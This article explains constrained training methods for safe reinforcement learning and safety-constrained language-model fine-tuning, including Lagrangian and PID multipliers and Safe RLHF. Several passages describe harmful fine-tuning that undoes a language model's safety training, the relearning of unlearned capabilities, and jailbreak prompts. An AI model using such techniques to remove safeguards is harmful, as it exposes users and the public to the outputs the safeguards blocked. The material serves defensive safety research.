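# When loss gradients point toward unsafe behaviour: which constraint methods hold

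## What it means for a constraint to hold when the loss favours breaking it

Constrained training improves a machine-learning model on a task while keeping some measured harm at or below a stated limit. Engineers use it for robots that learn by trial and error and, more recently, for language models that undergo further training after their developers have made them safe. The limit is hard to keep when the model would score better by exceeding it, because training then keeps pushing the model toward the violation.

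Four families of methods address the hard case. Lagrangian methods add the harm to the training objective, with a weight that rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. Projection methods replace an update or action that would break the limit with the nearest one that stays within it. Barrier functions impose a penalty that grows as the system nears the limit, or restrict how fast it may approach. Unlearning tries to remove the harmful knowledge or capability from the model.

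All four act on the same procedure. A neural network has many adjustable parameters, written θ, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss L(θ), a number that gets smaller as the network does better on its task. The gradient ∇L(θ) consists of the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. Since each step is computed from the loss, a harm that the loss does not include has no effect on the step.

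In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks actions) to maximise the total reward. Maximising reward is the same as minimising a loss equal to minus the reward, so the argument below covers both. A safety cost is a number, separate from the reward or the loss, that measures harm. A safety constraint requires this cost to stay at or below a limit d.

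### A robot and a language model

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that became a standard test for such methods. In one of the simplest tasks, a small robot that can turn and drive has to reach a series of goal positions. It earns reward for progress toward each goal and a bonus on arrival. Some circles on the floor are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each time step inside one adds 1 to the safety cost. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the hazards often lie in the path to the goal, so the shortest route to the reward runs through them. Ray and colleagues let each episode last 1,000 steps and set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode.

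The language-model case comes from *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), in which Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned (further trained) models that already had safety training. In the harshest version, half of the 1,000 training examples were ordinary, such as school mathematics problems with solutions, and the other half were harmful requests with harmful answers. The loss was the usual one for language models, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the answers in the data. Making the harmful answers more probable therefore lowers the loss, just as making the correct solutions more probable does.

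The safety cost is measured on a separate set of 5,000 prompts with safe answers. For each prompt, it is the drop in the log-probability of the safe answer since fine-tuning began, so a positive value means the model has become less likely to give that answer. The limit is therefore relative to the starting model, even if that model has faults.

The pressure to break the constraint comes from a different source in each case. Harm to the robot is a side effect of a good route, and a different floor layout would remove it. In the poisoned data, the harm is half of what the loss measures. Entesari and Fazlyab add that safety can also deteriorate when the fine-tuning data is benign, which makes their case more like the robot's.

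### The constrained problem and its optimality conditions

Both cases have the same mathematical form:

minimise L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d,

where C(θ) is the safety cost of the model with parameters θ. The safety boundary is the set of parameter values at which C(θ) exactly equals d. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out an advantage of writing the limit down in this way. A stated level is a claim about the model that is true or false, and anyone can check it. A developer who instead adds the cost to the loss with some fixed weight commits to no level at all, and can relax the requirement later under the name of tuning.

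To describe the solution, one combines the loss and the constraint into a single function, the Lagrangian, L(θ) + λ(C(θ) − d). The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the standard conditions for an optimum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. With one constraint there are four:

1. C(θ) ≤ d: the constraint holds.
2. λ ≥ 0: the weight on the cost is never negative.
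3. λ(C(θ) − d) = 0: either the solution lies on the safety boundary or λ is zero (complementary slackness).
4. ∇L(θ) + λ∇C(θ) = 0: the gradient of the loss and the weighted gradient of the cost cancel.

A one-parameter example illustrates these conditions and will be used again for each family of methods. The problem is to minimise (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The unconstrained minimum is at θ = 3, where the loss is 0, but the best permitted value is θ = 1, where the loss is 4. The slope of the loss at θ = 1 is 2(θ − 3) = −4, so gradient descent on the loss alone would push θ upward with strength 4. The slope of the constraint function θ is 1. The fourth condition is therefore −4 + λ = 0, which gives λ = 4, and the other three conditions also hold.

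In ordinary training the gradient shrinks to zero as the model approaches a minimum, and the process comes to rest by itself. Here it does not. At θ = 1 the loss pulls with strength 4 on the first day of training and on the last. The same is true for a network with billions of parameters. Wherever λ is positive, the fourth condition gives ∇L = −λ∇C, and a small step −η∇L then changes the safety cost by approximately

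−η ∇C · ∇L = ηλ‖∇C‖²,

which is greater than zero. The optimum of the constrained problem is thus a point from which any plain step on the loss leads straight over the boundary. Something has to supply the opposing force at every step for as long as training on that loss goes on.

Away from the optimum, the degree of conflict between reward and safety varies. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) compares the update direction that improves reward with the one that improves safety, and treats the two as conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90°. Early in training the angle may well be below 90°, and a single step can then improve both. At the optimum of a problem with one active constraint, the angle is 180°.

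The multiplier λ also measures how fast the best attainable loss falls as the limit loosens. Let p(u) be the lowest loss attainable when the limit is d + u instead of d. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that λ = −p′(0) where p is differentiable and the usual regularity conditions hold. In the example, λ is 4 and a limit of 1 + u gives a best loss of (2 − u)². Loosening the limit by 0.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, which is close to the estimate of 4 × 0.1 = 0.40. Tightening it by 0.1 raises the loss to 4.41. The estimate is accurate only for small changes. Loosening the limit by 2 removes the conflict entirely and lowers the loss by 4, half the estimate of 8.

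Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ the same way. A high value at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. λ is therefore a rough measure of how strongly the objective pushes against the constraint, but its value depends on the units of the safety cost. Counting that cost in hundreds of steps instead of single steps multiplies λ by a hundred and changes nothing else, so multipliers from different problems cannot be compared.

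In a convex problem, where the loss and the constraint both curve upward, any point that meets the four conditions is optimal. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a point that meets the conditions is only a candidate. Ramirez and colleagues discuss a small example: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.6, the solution is x ≈ 0.64 and the multiplier is 0.75. The slopes of the loss and the weighted constraint cancel there, but the point is a maximum of the weighted sum cos x + 0.75 sin x, so descent on that sum from either side would move away from the solution.

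### Active constraints, and how to recognise one

A constraint is active here if training without it would break the limit. If training would stay within the limit anyway, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect. With a limit of 4 instead of 1 in the example, the optimum is θ = 3, which is within the limit. Every constraint method would then keep to the limit, but so would training without one. An experiment on an inactive constraint therefore doesn't test the method, however good the reported safety figures are.

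To test whether the loss favours breaking a constraint, one can train without it, from the same starting point and on the same data, and measure the safety cost. Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained agents to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Trained for reward alone, PPO exceeded the cost limit in all 26 of their single-agent tasks. The cost ranged from 1.31 times the limit, for a four-legged robot pushing a box, to about 38 times, for a simulated humanoid whose reward grows with its speed. On the goal-reaching task with the small driving robot, it was 1.93 times the limit. All 26 constraints are therefore active, but the pressure to break them differs enormously, so success on the box-pushing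 task is weak evidence that a method will work on the humanoid.

Entesari and Fazlyab gave language models 700 held-out harmful prompts and measured the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 0.350 after its safety training. Fine-tuning on the half-poisoned mathematics data with no defence raised it to 0.637 (standard deviation 0.047 over three runs). Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.170 to 0.633 in the same runs.

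The check includes the rise in accuracy because a model that has failed to learn the task may look safe merely because training had little effect on it. The number of runs also matters when the pressure is weak. With 5% of harmful examples in a sentiment-classification data set, undefended fine-tuning of the same model raised the harmful share only from 0.350 to 0.425, with a standard deviation of 0.040. A single run could easily miss or exaggerate a difference that small.

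### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the constrained problem, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward r and a safety cost c for each action in each state, and a limit d. The task is to find the policy π that solves

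maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where the sums run over the steps t of an episode and E denotes the average over everything random: the starting state, the environment and the policy's own choices. Many authors also discount later steps by a factor below 1. Ray and colleagues leave the discount out of the problem they score, so that the cost is simply the number of unsafe steps.

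Kushwaha and colleagues recount Eitan Altman's 1999 result that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to choose actions at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route through the hazard has a cost of 50 per episode, the detour has a cost of zero, and the limit is 25. A robot that picks the direct route half of the time has an average cost of exactly 25, and it earns more reward than one that always takes the detour. It satisfies the constraint because the limit applies to the average, even though half of its episodes have twice that cost.

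### Limits on the average, on the share of bad cases, and on every step

Whether that robot is acceptable depends on what the limit was meant to restrict. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) distinguishes seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three broad types matter most when choosing a method. Let Z be the total cost of one episode, or the loss of safety on one prompt.

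- An average constraint requires E[Z] ≤ d. This is the CMDP's constraint and by far the most common in practice.
- A chance constraint requires P(Z > τ) ≤ α: at most a share α of cases may be worse than a threshold τ.
- A per-step constraint requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every single step, with probability 1.

Constraints on an average work well for harms that add up, such as energy use or wear. They work badly for a robot arm's torque limit because, as Kushwaha and colleagues observe, exceeding it even once can permanently damage the hardware. Such requirements need per-step constraints, which are much harder to learn. Engineers often enforce these from outside the policy, with a safety filter that corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

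A limit on an average guarantees little about individual cases, and the proof is short. Entesari and Fazlyab take a permitted mean μ, a threshold τ above it, and a share α such that ατ < μ. Let Z equal τ + η with probability α and zero otherwise, where η > 0 is small enough that α(τ + η) ≤ μ. The mean of Z is α(τ + η), which is within the limit, yet Z exceeds the threshold in a share α of cases. A model can therefore pass a test of its average while failing badly and predictably on a fixed fraction of inputs.

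Under the robot's limit of 25, a policy could spend 120 steps inside hazards in every fifth episode and none in the others, for an average of 24. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of cases with a cost at or above τ to at most μ/τ, where μ is the average cost. No more than a quarter of episodes could therefore reach 100 unsafe steps. This bound does not apply to the language-model cost, which can be negative. Slight increases in the probability of safe answers to many easy prompts can offset a collapse on a few hard ones, leaving the average unchanged.

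A low enough limit on the average number of unsafe steps also limits the probability that an episode contains any. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations to each other. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability is never more than 1. A limit of 0.01 ensures that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero. A cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability 1, so the average constraint becomes an almost certain one. The experiments accordingly report the probability of safety beside the reward.

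A chance constraint limits how often the threshold is crossed, but not by how much. A model that is slightly too permissive on one prompt in twenty meets a 5% limit, and so does one that is disastrous on the same prompts. When severity matters, one can instead limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst cases. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this measure does not usually fit the linear structure of the CMDP and requires specialised algorithms.

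### Three meanings of "hold"

Deciding on the type of limit still leaves open when it has to hold, and "constraint satisfaction" can mean quite different things in different papers.

In the weakest sense, a constraint holds if the finished model satisfies it, even if earlier versions violated it during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons judge algorithms this way, by the reward and cost of the final policy. To meet this standard, the developer must either control the update rule for long enough that training ends with the constraint satisfied, or save versions during training and keep one that complies. The chosen model still needs testing on new cases, because, as Ramirez and colleagues warn, a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

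A stronger meaning is that the constraint holds throughout training. This matters when violations during training do damage, such as when a physical robot learns among people, or when someone might use an intermediate version of the model. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it by the cost rate, which is the sum of all safety costs during training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the rate should not exceed 0.025. They concede that the measure hides swings. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25.

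To keep a constraint satisfied throughout training, the developer must control every update and start from a model that already complies. Noisy updates can break an active constraint because the optimum lies on its boundary, leaving no margin for an imprecise step. An agent also cannot avoid a hazard it has no means of recognising. Ray and colleagues remark that the standard algorithms, which have neither a model of the environment nor a memory of past experience, have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. Theoretical guarantees are also limited. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm has a proof of safety during training or after convergence, and they record neither for the Lagrangian version of PPO.

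In the strongest sense, a constraint holds if its effect persists when somebody later trains the model without it. Ray and colleagues raised this as an open problem for robots, where an agent that learns to respect a safety requirement on one task may forget it on another because the objective has changed. Further training without the original constraint is normal for language models whose weights are public. Whoever does the next round of training controls the update rule, and may be careless or trying to undo the safeguards. The original developer controls only the parameters from which that round starts.

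The one-variable example shows what happens when the constraint is dropped and the new loss resembles the old one. If θ starts at its constrained optimum of 1 and gradient descent runs on (θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.1, the first step takes θ to 1.4 and the second to 1.72. After ten steps θ is about 2.79, most of the way to the unconstrained optimum of 3. It makes no difference which method held θ at 1 beforehand, or how precisely, because the loss still has the same shape and gradient. The counterpart in language models is relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge through later fine-tuning. A method meant to withstand this has to change the shape of the loss around the starting point so that the path back is long or slow.

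A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping control of training. A company that fine-tunes the model on its customers' behalf still chooses the update rule, even if a customer supplies poisoned data. Until it releases the weights, it can keep applying the constraint at every step, so it only needs a method that holds throughout training.

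## Lagrangian methods: penalties whose weight adjusts during training

The simplest way to counteract an unsafe loss gradient is a fixed penalty. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows as the model goes further past the safety limit, and chooses the term's weight in advance. Whether the constraint holds depends largely on how steeply the penalty rises right at the limit.

### Fixed penalties

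In the earlier one-parameter example, the loss is (θ − 3)² and the limit is θ ≤ 1. A quadratic penalty adds (c/2)(θ − 1)² whenever θ is above 1. The slope of the sum is 2(θ − 3) + c(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 1 + 4/(c + 2), so training settles at 1.33 for c = 10 and at 1.04 for c = 100. No finite weight brings θ all the way down to 1, because the penalty's slope is zero there while the loss's slope is −4. Larger weights also require smaller steps, because gradient descent settles only if the step size is below 2/(c + 2). A step size of 0.1 works for c = 10 but not for c = 100.

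A linear penalty, w × max(0, θ − 1), keeps its full slope up to the boundary. With w = 3 it is too weak, and θ settles at 1.5. From w = 4 upwards, the minimum is at exactly θ = 1. This threshold weight is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, and optimisation theorists call a penalty exact when its weight reaches it. The developer therefore only needs a safe overestimate of the multiplier. But the sum of the loss and the penalty has a kink at the boundary, where its slope jumps from −4 to w − 4. With w = 10 and a step size of 0.1, θ keeps jumping between about 0.4 and 1.4 unless the step size shrinks over time.

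The Lagrangian adds λ(θ − 1) without a max, so the term applies on both sides of the limit and also rewards lowering θ below 1, which the constraint doesn't require. For a fixed λ the minimum is at θ = 3 − λ/2, which is 1.5 for λ = 3 and 0.5 for λ = 5. A fixed weight therefore has to be exactly 4 to put the minimum at the limit.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to choose the right multiplier. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten runs for each, and plotted total reward against cost. The slope of that curve, which equals the multiplier at the optimum, varies a great deal even within one task. For a one-legged hopping robot, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep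 again. A developer who has found a multiplier that suits one cost limit therefore still knows little about which multiplier would suit another.

Even the best multiplier from such a sweep is unreliable. On a task where a small robot circles an area, policies trained with that multiplier had an average cost of 4.75 against a limit of 25, so they gave up reward for safety that the limit did not require. On a task that rewards a four-legged robot for speed, the average cost was 0.52 and the average total reward was −2,602. A multiplier that adjusted during training raised that reward to 3,387, although the average cost of 27.75 was slightly over the limit.

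### Primal-dual updates

Primal-dual methods set the weight by feedback from the measured cost. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Measure the current safety cost C(θ). In reinforcement learning, this means running the policy for some episodes and averaging.
2. Update the model with the current multiplier: θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ∇C(θ)).
3. Update the multiplier with the cost from step 1: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(θ) − d)), where α is the multiplier's own step size.

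The parameters θ are the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. Any point where steps 2 and 3 leave θ and λ unchanged satisfies the KKT conditions.

The path to that point can be long. Here is the example with η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, starting from θ = 0 and λ = 0:

| Step | θ | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| 12 | 1.69 | 4.37 |
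| 17 | 0.90 | 5.24 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 4.60 |
| 36 | 1.12 | 3.79 |

θ crosses the limit at step 2, while the multiplier is still at zero. It peaks at 2.18 at step 7, when λ is less than half of the 4 needed to hold the boundary. Since λ rises for as long as θ is above 1, it reaches its highest value just as θ gets back under the limit. The surplus pushes θ down to 0.63, λ falls, and a second overshoot follows. Each swing is about a third the size of the one before, and the pair eventually settles at θ = 1 and λ = 4.

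This delay between the violation and the response is dual lag. It arises because λ is a running sum of past excesses. Adding up step 3 over T iterations from λ = 0 gives

average excess over the run ≤ λ_T / (αT).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks toward zero during training. In the example, the bound is 4/(0.5 × 100) = 0.08 after 100 steps. When theorists prove that a primal-dual method satisfies a constraint "on average", they mean this result. The average is taken over successive versions of the model, in addition to the average over episodes in the constraint itself.

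By the same sum, a multiplier that starts at zero can reach 4 only through violations, which here must add up to a net excess of 8. Starting values near zero are still common. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, starts λ at 0.001 with a cost limit of 25. Even if λ starts at 4 and θ at 0, the multiplier drops while θ is below the limit, and θ then overshoots to 1.44.

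The multiplier's step size, α, also involves a trade-off. In the example, the swings never die out if α is above 2 and disappear if it is below 0.1, but at α = 0.05 the net excess on the way to λ = 4 is 80 instead of 8. Ji and colleagues describe the same pattern in Safety-Gymnasium, where a high rate makes the multiplier oscillate and a low one slows convergence. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) advises a rate far below the policy's. That is sensible if only the final policy matters, but it lengthens the period in which the penalty is too weak to prevent violations during training.

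### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The cost is the quantity to regulate, the limit is its target, and the multiplier is the control input, like the heater setting under a thermostat. The ordinary update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated difference between the cost and the limit. The cost and the multiplier then oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, a familiar sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

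The standard remedy is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess over the limit, and I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to a violation at once, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

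Adding a proportional gain of 3 to the example lowers the peak from 2.18 to 1.68, and θ then returns to 1 without dipping below it. The net excess is still 8, because the proportional term is zero once θ is back at the limit. The running sum must then supply the whole multiplier of 4, and it grows only while θ is above the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, including tasks with a four-legged robot. The ordinary method produced swings or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments, and proportional control removed most of them across a wide range of integral gains. A high integral gain alone also suppressed the swings, but it reduced reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes and disrupted learning. On one task, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

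They also divided the combined gradient by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the step too large. The right λ depends on the units of reward and cost, so rescaling the rewards would otherwise mean retuning every gain. To avoid this, they scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

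The most recent refinement, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the multiplier using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller's target starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to the limit, so a large initial excess no longer makes the multiplier rise sharply. The controller also estimates how much noise and the policy's own learning change the cost, and compensates for them. With the target fixed at the limit and suitable gains, the formula reduces to PID.

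The table gives PPO's results on four tasks with small wheeled robots, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, followed by the average cost during training.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8%, 84.1 | 85.1%, 69.0 | 50.2%, 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7%, 33.5 | 52.8%, 31.2 | 21.4%, 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9%, 54.2 | 72.3%, 49.0 | 47.1%, 30.1 |
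| RacecarPush | 57.9%, 35.5 | 70.8%, 49.7 | 47.3%, 29.4 |

ADRC has the lowest violation rate on all four tasks, while PID does worse than the ordinary update on two of them. None of the three updates comes close to satisfying the constraint throughout training, and even with ADRC the average cost is over the limit on three tasks. On CarButton, Zhang and colleagues also tried DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored past experience, and about 99% of episodes were over the limit whichever update they used.

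Violation rates are easy to misread because a policy can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in half of its episodes. With DDPG and ADRC on CarCircle, for example, the average cost was 23.8, below the limit of 25, but 51.5% of episodes exceeded that limit. A rate far below half usually means that the controller is keeping the average well under the limit, which can reduce the reward. For the hopping robot with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from PID's 39.3% to 0.9%. It also lowered the average cost from 24.4 to 12.0 and the reward from 1,448 to 1,081. A developer could get part of the same effect by training with an ordinary multiplier and a stricter limit, as Spoor and colleagues also suggest.

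ADRC still needs tuning, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid that. On RacecarGoal with PPO, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20.4% to 70.0%, though every setting they tried beat PID's 79.3%. Much of the benefit comes from the moving target: removing it raised the rate from 33.1% to 65.4%.

Spoor and colleagues compared the final policies produced by the ordinary update, PID and the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits on each of their eight tasks, using the last 5% of training. The ordinary update kept the mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, while PID and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. This is weak evidence against PID itself, because their controller had no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001, where Stooke and colleagues had used 0.25 and 1. They tested a common default configuration, though, so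 a developer who switches to PID without tuning it should probably expect little improvement.

Individual runs can also exceed the limit when the mean is within it. For the hopping robot with a limit of 25, the ordinary update had a mean cost of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2 over ten runs. Several of those runs were probably over the limit, so a developer who trains only once could get a policy that exceeds it.

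### Guarantees for the model that is deployed

The bound on the average excess applies to the whole sequence of models, but a developer deploys just one. The theory handles this with a mixture policy, which keeps every version from training and picks one at random each time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the version picked may violate the constraint badly. In practice people deploy the final version, which the bound does not cover individually. They need last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final model itself approaches the constrained optimum.

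With ordinary updates, the latest point can fail to converge even in very simple problems. In the example, the swings die out because the loss is curved. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) considers a case without curvature, where the objective is the product of the two variables, x × y. Each update with step size α then multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). For α = 0.1 this factor is only 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. The average of all the points can still be close to the solution while the latest one spirals away.

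The augmented Lagrangian method, long established in constrained optimisation, tackles this by combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. In the example, one first minimises

(θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1) + (β/2)(θ − 1)²

completely for the current λ, and then adds β(θ − 1) to λ. (For an inequality constraint, the extra terms switch off once θ is far enough below the limit.) With β = 10 and λ = 0, the first round gives θ = 1.33, the same leak as with the quadratic penalty alone. The multiplier then rises to 3.33 and the second round gives 1.06. The third gives 1.01. The leak vanishes without any increase in β, because the multiplier gradually replaces the force that the quadratic term had to supply. There is also no separate step size to choose for λ.

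Lu and colleagues apply a version of this method to CMDPs. They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best attainable reward, and within ε of satisfying the constraint, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that each round solves its inner problem to a tolerance that tightens as the rounds go on. For problems small enough to list every state and action, they show how to do this with a number of gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many evaluations. For large neural networks, nothing guarantees an accurate inner solution. On the Safety-Gymnasium control tasks, their method performed about as well as Lagrangian PPO, so its advantage is mainly theoretical so far.

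### Language models and Safe RLHF

The robot's safety cost is the number of unsafe steps, which the simulator counts exactly. There is no such count for a language model's answers, so developers train a second model to score the answers for safety.

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. A further penalty keeps the model close to where it started. This penalty is a weight β (unrelated to the β above) times the KL divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved.

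*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. Training then maximises the average reward subject to the average cost being no higher than zero, where a positive cost means a harmful answer. The algorithm is PPO with an adjustable multiplier, essentially the same as for the robots. The developers ran three rounds, each with a new reward model and cost model, producing the models Beaver-v1 to v3.

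*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a data set of human judgements on helpfulness and harm, reports that the method lowered the cost scores of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A cost model produced these scores, so they show that the constrained training achieved its objective, but not whether a human reader would find the answers less harmful.

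Several later methods keep the two scores but change how they use them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

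Li and colleagues keep the primal-dual loop and try to stabilise it. Their optimistic method computes a provisional update of the policy and the multiplier, then uses this prediction to correct the actual update. In their experiments, they implement this for the multiplier by replacing the measured excess g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which is g_t plus its latest change. Summed over time, this gives a running total plus a term proportional to the current excess, so it amounts to proportional-integral control with two equal gains, applied to the logarithm of λ. Researchers in control engineering and game theory have thus arrived at nearly the same correction.

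The optimistic method's final policy and multiplier provably converge to the optimum if training can set the probability of every answer directly, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires bounded scores, a starting model that gives every answer some probability, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin. Because a real language model has limited parameters and noisy gradients, it is only guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the approximation errors.

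To test it, they fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, and the optimistic version ended with better reward and safety scores than the ordinary one. This shows that the correction tolerates poor tuning, but not whether it helps a well-tuned run.

### The case for going back to a fixed penalty

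Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the adjustable multiplier is more trouble than it is worth. It needs tuning, it can make training unstable, and its guarantee covers an average over versions of the model, which is no use for a large network because nobody can average those versions or deploy them all. They return to the linear penalty with a max, and maximise

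average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

with a fixed λ. Unlike a fixed multiplier in the ordinary Lagrangian, this penalty stops at the limit, so an overestimate of λ does not push the model toward ever lower cost.

Their theorem is that if the reward has absolute value at most R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy. A compliant policy incurs no penalty, so a violating one can score higher only if its extra reward outweighs λ times its excess. The extra reward is limited, so the excess is too. The bound R_max/ε is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the extra reward can be twice as large, so λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

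The theorem offers less protection than the word "certifiable" suggests. It applies to the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which PPO does not necessarily find. The weight it requires can also be very large, such as 100 for a maximum reward of 10 and an ε of 0.1. Pandit and colleagues do not compute R_max and instead choose a moderate λ by experiment. Their method is therefore a reasonable heuristic with one less thing to adjust during training.

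In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half, their model had a win rate of 0.595 over Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 0.544 for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, 14 of its answers were unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's, but their own cost model did the scoring. They replaced both the penalty and the cost model, so these results cannot show how much the fixed penalty contributed, and the cost model may well have mattered more.

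### When the measured cost is wrong

The multiplier λ enforces a limit on whatever cost is used to set it, even if that cost is inaccurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), which worked with robots, first considered setting λ from the predictions of a safety critic, a network that predicts future cost. Bias in the critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. Setting λ from the actual cost of each episode solved the problem, but with language models there is no actual cost to use instead.

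Pandit and colleagues found large errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. It gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to an answer that refused a request and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of the words in the answer. It rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe, and human experts judged 8 of those to be unsafe. The experts confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe, so the cost model must have rated more than 600 safe answers as unsafe.

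Part of the problem is how the cost model was trained. It was trained to rank pairs of answers by harmfulness as well as to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the ranking term raises the score of the slightly worse one, and Pandit and colleagues construct a case in which this causes a safe answer to be scored as unsafe. They trained their own cost model only on safe and unsafe labels.

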